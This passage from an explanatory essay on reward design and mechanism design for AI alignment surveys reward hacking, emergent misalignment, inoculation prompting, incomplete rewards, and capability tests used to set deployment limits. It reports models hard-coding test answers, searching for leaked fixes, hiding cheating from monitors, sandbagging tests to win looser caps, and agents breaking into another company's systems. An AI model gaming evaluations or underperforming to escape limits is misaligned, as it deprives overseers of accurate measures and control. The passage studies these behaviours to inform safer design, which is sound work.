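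Turner disputes the objection that training, by selecting for high reward, must eventually produce agents that seek it. Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training selects just as strongly for going to red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who care about food and friends. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

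The best reply came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the discussion below the essay. He agrees that trained policies probably aren't pure optimisers of anything. But once a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the first over time. The two policies would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which it doesn't in practice. Suppose human graders misjudge 3% of answers. A policy of trying to please the graders can earn points on those answers that a policy of trying to be right would lose. Lukas Finnveden argued similarly in the same discussion that a system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what its raters will like.

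Steve Byrnes took a position in between, arguing that reward and task completion go together early in training, so an agent may come to want either or both. Details of the algorithm can then matter more than a small advantage in reward. If the agent already cares about the task by the time it understands the training process, it may also avoid experiences that would change that.

Christiano's argument is stronger for language models than for robots with buttons. A language model has been trained on text about rewards and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. Turner's essay did not analyse this case, and Turner has since conceded that it weakens one of the essay's arguments. The claim that reward doesn't *automatically* become the agent's goal still seems right, but the forecast of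 how often it will is much less certain.

Under either answer, a designer can't treat the reward she sets as the agent's payoff. If Turner is right, the agent wants something that was correlated with reward in training, and she has to find out what. If Christiano is right, the agent does respond to rewards as the theorems require, but it responds to the rewards it will actually get, including any grading errors. Such an agent would also take the reward without doing the task if it could.

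### Narrow training and broad change

In CoinRun, the wrong lesson affected only how the agent played the game, but what a language model learns in training can affect its behaviour much more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning models on a narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, made them more likely to promote anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

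They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers without assigning rewards. But the update is similar to the one above. For each example, it moves the parameters along $\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid x)$, as if the example had received a reward one point above the baseline.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on examples of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Training the model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, seems harmless, but it also made the model misaligned more broadly. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

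Training on reward hacking doesn't lead to broader misalignment in every model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three open models of about 30 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, then asked them eight open-ended questions with a system prompt that invited bad behaviour. Qwen's share of misaligned answers rose from 12% before fine-tuning to 30% after. Gemma's barely changed, from 11.8% to 12.7%, and OLMo gave no misaligned answers either time.

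Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to build its products. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern in its own training runs. Misalignment rose when the model began to hack its reward, but not in runs where it never learned to.

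### The same answers under different instructions

*Inoculation prompting*, a surprising remedy, leaves the bad examples in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The developer removes the instruction before deploying the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied this method to reward hacking in their reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6. In *Shallow Beliefs*, runs whose prompts presented hacking as acceptable ended up about as well aligned as runs that had never hacked.

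Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) offer the cleanest comparison in *Inoculation Prompting*, because they varied the prompts and kept the solutions the same. They fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen-2-7B, on Python problems whose example solutions all cheated by hard-coding the visible test's expected value. One version of the data had ordinary prompts, and the others added an instruction, such as to write code that works only on the provided test case. Models trained with an added instruction cheated less afterwards and solved more problems than those trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tried, they also solved more problems than the original model had before fine-tuning, even though every solution they were trained on cheated.

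Africa and Holmes report results for a version of the same task. They put the instruction on the cheating examples and mixed in clean examples under other prompts, so the improvement isn't due to the instruction alone. The table shows the percentage of new problems on which each model hard-coded its answer.

| Model | Trained without the instruction | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained with it, tested with it | Before training, tested with it |
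|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 | 40.1 |

Training made Qwen and OLMo cheat far more readily, but mostly only when asked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the prompts that a deployed model normally receives.

A user can trigger the misalignment by typing the instruction used in training. When Africa and Holmes trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the instruction made 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They therefore trained another version with an invented token in place of the English instruction. The deployed model's vocabulary didn't include this token, and the figure fell to 0.1%. Their method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and they cite work in which inoculation gave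 only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad answer less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of an example answer in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a model would cheat 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time with the instruction, the instruction reduces that factor from 0.98 to 0.10. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases.

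The fifth case doesn't fit this account so well, because the instructions worked even though none of them got the untrained Qwen-2-7B to cheat at all. Small changes in wording also matter more than we would expect from it. On a task about agreeing with a user's arithmetic, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

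Part of the benefit may come from training under one prompt and testing under another, as Riché and Warncke have argued. That can't explain all of it, because unrelated instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests, as did a placebo in Tan and colleagues' experiments that was worded almost like the effective instruction but didn't mention faulty code. What the instruction means to the model clearly matters, but teaching it the same idea in another way may not work. *Shallow Beliefs* also describes an attempt to use synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model professed the belief under questioning and even in debate, but the training didn't protect it from emergent misalignment.

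In mechanism design, two schemes that assign the same payoff to every action give an agent the same incentives, so a designer can choose whichever is more convenient. In these experiments, however, developers trained models on the same cheating answers, through reward or imitation, and got agents that behaved differently in settings where neither scheme applied. Inoculation probably works largely because the instruction to cheat changes the task, since a model that cheats when told to is being obedient. The designer therefore has to know what disposition an answer expresses, which a table of payoffs doesn't show.

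### When the response to a reward is known

There is a common setting in which incentive theory fits well. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and $\rho_0(y)$ for the reference model's probability. The aim is to maximise

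$$\sum_y\rho(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y\rho(y)\log\frac{\rho(y)}{\rho_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how much drifting costs. The solution is

$$\rho^*(y)=\frac{\rho_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $\rho^*$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\rho$ and $\rho^*$, which is largest when $\rho=\rho^*$.

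Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer gets a weight of $0.9\times e^0=0.9$ and the second $0.1\times e^2\approx0.74$. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45.

Here reward acts like a payment. Rearranging the objective shows that $\beta\log\rho_0(y)$ acts as the agent's own payoff $u$, alongside a term that favours spreading probability over several answers. In the example, the agent prefers the first answer by $0.5\times\log 9\approx1.1$. A reward of 1 doesn't quite offset that, so the second answer's probability stays just under one half. The designer can also learn the agent's type, which is usually the hard part, by sampling answers from the reference model.

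*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this response to set up a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best reply. The leader chooses the rewards, and the language model responds according to the formula. The leader wants to maximise the user's benefit, and the paper starts from the premise that she shouldn't use the user's preferences unchanged as the reward.

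In their example, a model before training gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values these at 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. If the leader uses those values as rewards, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average value rises to 1.69. The leader exaggerates the user's preference to offset the model's bias.

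She can't exaggerate without limit. A learned reward only estimates what users value and omits some of it, and a model pushed too far from its reference starts to exploit the reward's errors or produce incoherent text. Wang and colleagues therefore cap rewards at some level $B$, and they prove that the best reward under the cap gives $B$ to answers worth more to the user than a threshold and 0 to answers worth less. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving, because moving probability towards any answer better than the average raises the average.

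Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the user, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the cap lets the leader multiply an answer's weight by up to 10, she should reward only the best answer. The user then gets 2.21 on average, and the answer worth 2 falls below that threshold. If the cap is 3, she should reward the top two answers equally, for an average of 1.83. The second-best answer earns either the full reward or nothing, depending on the cap, even though its value to the user is the same in both cases.

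The researchers tested a smoothed version on two 8-billion-parameter models, estimating the threshold from ten sampled answers per prompt. It gave the highest average reward in every setting they report, by modest margins. For example, with Qwen3-8B on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, one decoding method scored 3.23 with the ordinary reward and 3.33 with the shaped one, compared with 2.76 for the unmodified model. GPT-4 judged the shaped answers better than or tied with those from the ordinary reward in about 67% of comparisons.

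These tests applied the reward while the model was writing, by reweighting its next-token choices. The parameters didn't change, so the follower in the game remained the same agent. The researchers leave shaping during training to future work, and there the analogy with payment holds less well. Suppose a developer trains the two-answer model above to the optimum, then repeats the process with the same rewards, using the trained model as the new reference model. The probability of the second answer rises from 45% after the first round to 86% after the second. Paying an employee the same wage for a second year doesn't strengthen the incentive, but the same rewards move the model further because the second round starts from a model that the first round already changed.

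The formula also treats each prompt separately. If all the rewards concern coding questions, the optimum for every other prompt is to answer exactly as the reference model would. Emergent misalignment departs from that optimum. It can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and developers normally measure the penalty only on the training prompts. A designer who has trained on coding questions can use the formula to predict the model's code, but she has to test its other answers.

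## Incomplete rewards and unlisted actions

Even if a trained model's goal matched its reward exactly, the designer would still have to write the reward down, and she can't list everything she cares about or everything the model might do to earn a high score. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The system drove in circles through the same targets and never finished the race.

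Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this example to compare a reward function with an employment contract. A *complete contingent contract* is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. People almost never write one, because they fail to foresee some events and covering others would cost more than it saves. Some qualities also matter to both sides but could not be verified by a court.

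Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. The developer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is much harder. Some gaps are deliberate. Firms leave contract terms open because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and developers likewise expect to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so the designer's task is to choose a good incomplete reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

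### What fills the gaps for employees

Employers get good work out of very incomplete contracts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase is in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on boxes. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either.

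The person's contract has *implied terms*, which are obligations that courts and custom add to the written ones. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, or may lose the job and find the next one harder to get. They may also feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so the written contract doesn't need to mention vases.

Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need, the vase hardly matters, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an aligned system will need to be able, as people are, to predict which actions a community would condemn and to treat that condemnation as a reason not to take them. Language models have become much better at predicting this since 2018, because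 they learn about human norms from text, but a model can describe a norm accurately without giving it any weight when it acts.

### What an omission costs

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the capped rewards described earlier, call this account mostly conceptual. It doesn't quantify the harm caused by leaving a term out of the reward. A designer might hope that a reward covering most of what she values would deliver most of the benefit.

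Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete reward eventually leaves the designer worse off than before the agent started. Suppose the designer values two things, in amounts $x$ and $y$, and her utility is $\ln x+\ln y$. The resources allow a total of 10, so $x+y=10$ when the agent uses them all. She rewards the agent only for $x$.

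| $x$ (rewarded) | $y$ (omitted) | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the agent starts at (2, 8), its work helps her at first. Past (5, 5) it harms her, although the reward keeps rising. Adding the last hundredths of a unit to $x$ gives her almost no benefit and uses up nearly all the remaining $y$.

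In the general model, the world has $L$ attributes that the designer values. Her utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. A resource constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises continuously with each attribute, determines which states $s$ are possible, and no attribute can fall below its own floor. The reward, or *proxy*, is any continuous function that rises with each of the attributes it covers, and it covers fewer than $L$ of them. The agent pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or upwards forever if there is no highest value. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility $m$, the set

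$$\{s:\;C(s)\le 0\ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge m\}$$

is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $m$. The designer's utility then eventually falls to $m$ or below, however low $m$ is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy value among the possible states worth at least $m$ to the designer. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The proxy is now higher than in any state worth at least $m$, so the new state must be worth less than $m$. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually reach a state worth less than $m$.

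The theorem depends on its conditions. If utility were $x+y$, the agent could exchange $y$ for $x$ one for one without loss to the designer. The set of states worth at least 5 would be unbounded, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The floor matters too. In the example above, if $y$ can't fall below 1, the designer never does worse than 2.20. The theorem describes where optimisation ends but doesn't estimate how soon the harm begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises, which a penalty for drifting from a reference model also does.

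Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They calculated that when the proxy covers two of the four, the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start, whichever two it covers.

### Neglect without catastrophe

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a milder result from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang apply the model to an AI system that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and prove that the system puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover.

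Suppose a model has 10 units of effort to divide between making an answer pleasant and making it accurate, and each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer prefers an even split, which is worth 4.47 in total, but the evaluation covers only pleasantness. If the model gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's own aims, pleasantness counts twice as much as accuracy. Under the square-root rule, the model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of those weights, or 4 to 1, so it spends 8 units on pleasantness and 2 on accuracy. The total is then 4.24, a loss of about 5%.

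Even a model that ignored accuracy entirely would produce 3.16, because the neglected quality can't fall below zero in this example. When utility is logarithmic, the designer's loss is unbounded. Before applying either model, a designer needs to know how much harm could result from neglecting what she left out. A slightly inaccurate answer is usually tolerable, but neglecting safety may not be.

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that an agent will neglect qualities that aren't measured, which describes flattery and padding well. Their proof doesn't cover tampering with a test, where the agent changes the measurement itself. They offer only a conjecture about when a system would start to damage its own evaluation.

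They also argue that the problem grows as models gain tools. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so a testing budget that only doubles covers a smaller share of the possible faults. This assumes that each possible fault must be checked separately, at some minimum cost. A test of the finished product may check many combinations at once, so in practice the share could shrink much more slowly.

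A reward that omits nothing can still go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for a useful intermediate step. In its example, an agent that reaches the real goal earns a reward of $M$, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything similar again. If it stays at the intermediate step instead, it earns an average of $M/20$ per move. If the wait lasts 1,000 moves, pursuing the real goal earns only about $M/1000$ per move, so an agent that maximises average reward stays at the intermediate step.

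### Relaxing the theorem

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer benefits again if the agent leaves the omitted attributes as they are. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3), with 4 units of resources unused. If it is rewarded for $x$ and cannot change $y$, it moves to (7, 3), and the designer's utility rises from 2.20 to 3.04. This is difficult to achieve because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. The box-carrying robot would have to know that the vase was one of them.

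The designer can instead revise the reward at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent could destroy a huge amount of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ before her first check. Her only safe choice against such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as necessary to raise the rewarded ones.

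With an efficient agent, the designer should reward whatever currently adds most to her utility per unit of resources. At (2, 8), another unit of $x$ adds utility at a rate of 1/2 and another of $y$ at a rate of 1/8, so she rewards $x$. At (5, 5), the rates are equal, so she switches the agent off, and her utility is 3.22. She has to check often enough, relative to the agent's speed, to stop it before it goes too far. With more attributes, this method can stop short of the best possible state. The researchers show that combining both repairs reaches that state. The designer keeps rewarding the attributes with the highest and lowest rates, and the agent holds everything else fixed.

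These repairs require her to judge the state of the world better than she can describe it in a reward. That is often realistic, since people recognise many bad outcomes they would not have thought to rule out. The repairs don't help with harm she can't see.

A designer who revises the reward also gives up her commitment to it, and an agent that expects a change has a reason to influence it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the agent might withhold information from the designer so that she keeps the current reward.

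### Paying a share of the output

Economists also have a result for a designer who doesn't know everything the agent can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) considers a principal who hires an agent and sees only the output. She knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and she has no idea how likely they are. Her payment to the agent can be zero but not negative. Carroll judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her, considering every set of unlisted actions the agent might have.

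Suppose one known action produces output worth $y$ on average and costs the agent $c$. The principal pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the output. The known action would then leave the agent with $\alpha y-c$. It will choose something else only if that leaves it at least as well off, and no action has a negative cost, so its expected pay is at least $\alpha y-c$ whatever it does. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit she pays out. Her expected profit is therefore at least

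$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha y-c)\;=\;(1-\alpha)\left(y-\frac{c}{\alpha}\right).$$

The guarantee is largest when $\alpha=\sqrt{c/y}$, where it equals $(\sqrt y-\sqrt c)^2$. If $y$ is 100 and $c$ is 25, the best share is 1/2 and the guarantee is 25. The principal gets 50 if the agent takes the known action. The worst unlisted action costs the agent nothing and produces 50, so the agent earns 25 from either action, and the principal gets 25 from the unlisted one.

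Suppose the principal instead pays 50 whenever output reaches 80, and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes the known action, which always produces 100, both sides get the same as under the half share. But there might be a free action that produces exactly 80 half the time and nothing the other half. That action also earns the agent 25 on average, but leaves the principal with only 15. A reward for passing a test is a payment of this kind, since it gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark.

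Carroll proves that no other single contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one. The principal also can't improve the guarantee by offering a menu of contracts and letting the agent's choice reveal its unlisted actions. She can improve it by choosing the share at random, and *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large.

If the agent could pay in advance, a simpler solution would be for it to pay the principal 75 and keep all the output, so every loss would be its own. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent. A trained model has no money, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, basing the reward on the wider results of the work. In their example, the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might also reflect the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity.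 This would make some omissions less likely, but each of those results is another measurement, and the designer still has to choose which to include.

### When the agent can fake the output

Carroll's guarantee covers any unlisted action that affects the agent's pay through real output. It fails if the agent can change the record of the output. For example, under the contract that pays half, an agent who can fake an output of 100 at a cost of 5 receives 50 and gains 45.

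| Action | Cost to agent | Real output | Recorded output | Agent earns | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known action | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Worst action with honest records | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Faking | 5 | 0 | 100 | 45 | −50 |

Changing the share doesn't help, because faking brings the same pay as honest work and costs 20 less. Carroll acknowledges a similar limit, saying the model doesn't suit cases where the agent gets very large private benefits from bad actions, such as stealing all the output.

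Inspection can deter faking. If an inspector catches a fraction $d$ of fakes and the principal pays nothing for those, faking earns the agent $50(1-d)-5$ on average, so honest work is better when $d$ is above 40%. Raising the agent's share to 80% lowers this threshold to 25%, because the agent has more to lose, but it also lowers the guarantee against other unlisted actions from 25 to 13.75. Harder work requires much better inspection. If honest work costs 45 instead of 25, an agent who receives half of the output is left with only 5, and the inspector has to catch more than 80% of fakes.

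### How often models cheat

Developers commonly train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. The recorded output is the test result, which a model can fake by hard-coding the expected answers, as in the inoculation experiments.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in that set, which may have made it easier to exploit. But those tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked through different software.

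*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports reward-hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this comparison as suggestive evidence that the training affects the rate, and warns against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that warning. In its 21 text games with planted loopholes, a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole didn't predict whether it would exploit another.

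*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested current coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Each task had a known fix, which Gui had removed from the models' environment. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. Models usually began by working on the problem honestly and started searching when they got stuck, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. We would expect this pattern from the faking example, since faking becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder.

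Gui suggests instead that the models learned to search during training, in environments where developers had left the answers accessible. The evidence is consistent with either a learned habit or a response to the difficulty of the task. Searching during training would have helped mainly on problems the model couldn't solve, so a habit learned there would also appear mostly on hard problems. The difference matters to a designer because removing leaked answers from training should weaken a habit, but a model that compares its options would look for another way to fake the result.

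### One model with three scores

Cheating also makes it hard to find out what a model can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

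| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discards the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes rewards the model for the recorded output, as in the faking example. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

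The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and even the strictest rule penalises only the cheating that METR detects. METR notes that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Weaker rewards and better checks

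Some of the cheating that METR counts breaks rules stated in the task itself, so the incomplete written reward is not the only problem. A model that understood implied terms could still cheat in this way, and telling it more about what people want won't necessarily change that. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued, breaking a rule must also have some negative consequence for the agent.

Better checks penalize cheating if they catch enough of it, and debate between models is one proposal for providing them. Imperfect checks can also train a model to hide its cheating, because it keeps the reward when it isn't caught. This is why METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had found the problems, and METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer of them, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

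Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests rewarding the measurable part of a job less strongly. A school that pays teachers by test results encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. In the example based on Wang and Huang's model, cutting the evaluation's weight on pleasantness from 1 to 0.2 changes the split of effort from 8 and 2 to about 5.9 and 4.1, close to what the designer wants.

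This works because the example assumes the model already gives some weight to the designer's aims. A teacher on a fixed salary still has professional norms and perhaps some affection for the pupils. A developer who weakens the reward relies on the model having similar motives, and early in training it may have few of them.

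## Tests that decide what a system may do

A developer who can't rely on a model's motives can still limit its actions, and developers commonly set these limits after testing the model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that tie deployment to measured ability. OpenAI's policy, for example, bars deployment of a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

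Bergemann and colleagues treat a policy that ties a model's permissions to its test score as a mechanism, with the score as the agent's report and the permissions as the outcome. If a high score brings tighter limits, a model that prefers freedom of action has an incentive to *sandbag*, or deliberately score below its ability. They cite experiments in which models underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on general benchmarks. In other work they cite, models avoided using an ability during reinforcement learning, so the training never elicited it.

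### Hiding ability and faking it

In their model, an agent's type covers its preferences, abilities and information, including how much it will learn between reporting and acting. The designer announces how permissions and rewards will depend on the agent's report, with a reward of minus infinity representing a forbidden action. The report can be a test score, an action the agent proposes for approval, an answer in an interview or the agent's conduct during a trial period.

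An agent that can pass a test can always fail it on purpose, whereas a less able agent can only fail. Bergemann and colleagues write $t\trianglerighteq t'$ when type $t$ can pass every test that type $t'$ can. In the simplest case, $t$ can do everything $t'$ can and has information at least as good.

Their revelation principle requires that stronger types can send every message that weaker types can. The designer then loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which the agent does best by reporting its type honestly and following the recommended plan.

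Because imitation is one-sided, the designer only has to deter lies that the agent is able to tell. Weak agents can't get a high score, so she doesn't have to make one unattractive to them. The lie she has to deter is a capable agent deliberately scoring low to get the access meant for a harmless model, and then using the abilities it hid.

### A cap that depends on the score

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its software. Let $\theta$ be the size of the change that the software needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sees $\theta$ before it acts and the designer doesn't. If the agent makes a change of size $a$, the designer loses $(a-\theta)^2$. The agent loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it would like every change to be too large by its bias $b$. Its ability $c$ is the largest change it can make. The designer's only tool is a cap $\bar a$, and the agent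 then chooses

$$\min\{\theta+b,\;c,\;\bar a\}.$$

A lower cap reduces the excess, but it also blocks large changes when the software needs them. If the agent is able to reach the cap, the cap binds whenever $\theta$ is above $\bar a-b$, and the agent then makes a change of exactly $\bar a$. A fixed change does best when it equals the average need in those cases, which is halfway between $\bar a-b$ and 1. Setting $\bar a$ equal to this midpoint gives $\bar a=1-b$. For example, with a bias of 0.3 the best cap is 0.7, which binds for needs between 0.4 and 1. An agent whose ability is below $1-b$ never reaches that cap, so its ideal cap is its ability.

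A biased agent can be worth using under a cap even if using it without one would be worse than not using it at all. If the agent has a bias of 0.3 and no limits, the designer's average loss is 0.09. Without the agent, she could reduce the loss to 0.083 by making a change of 0.5 every time. Using the agent with a cap of 0.7 reduces it to 0.054. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly argues, in a more general setting, that delegating everything to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI's greater accuracy or reach brings enough benefit.

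If the designer knew each agent's ability and bias, she would give each its ideal cap. She needs an honest test to learn the ability, but every agent with a positive bias prefers a looser cap. Suppose a score of 0.8 earns a cap of 0.75 and a score of 1 earns a cap of 0.7. An agent that could score 1 will score 0.8 to get the looser cap. Honest testing therefore requires that the cap never falls as the score rises. This condition is also sufficient, because an agent then can't loosen its cap by scoring lower, and it can't score above its ability.

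Caps on low scorers matter too. A model with an ability of 0.5 can't make a change larger than 0.5, so capping it there has no effect on what it does. But if the designer leaves low scorers uncapped, a model with an ability of 1 can deliberately score 0.5 and then make any change within its ability.

### When bias falls or rises with ability

Suppose more capable models are better aligned, with abilities between 0.5 and 1 and $b(c)=0.5-0.4c$. The ideal cap then rises with ability, from 0.7 for the weakest type to 0.9 for the strongest. If the designer announces these caps, every agent will score as well as it can on the test. An agent with an ability of 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and a cap of 0.86. It would prefer the strongest type's cap, but it can't score high enough to get it. The designer does as well as if she had known every agent's ability and bias.

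Now suppose more capable models are more biased, with $b(c)=0.4c-0.1$. The ideal cap rises with ability until it reaches 0.786, where $c=1-b(c)$, and then falls to 0.70 for the strongest type. If the designer announces these caps, the strongest type will score 0.786 instead of 1. This raises its cap from 0.70 to 0.786 and cuts its average loss from 0.072 to 0.045. Every other type with ability above 0.786 will also score 0.786.

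The designer could avoid this by making the cap rise over these types, but she would then be giving the loosest caps to the most biased agents. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, she can do no better than a single cap $a^*$ for everyone. If some types' ability exceeds their ideal cap, as here, $a^*$ solves

$$(1-a^*)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl[b(c)^2\mid c>a^*\bigr].$$

The average includes only agents able to exceed the cap, because the cap doesn't change how the others behave. If abilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, $a^*$ is about 0.749. The designer could have set this cap without running a test.

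The table gives the designer's average loss under several policies when bias rises in this way. The last column gives each policy's improvement over having no cap, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Policy | Average loss, thousandths | Share of possible improvement |
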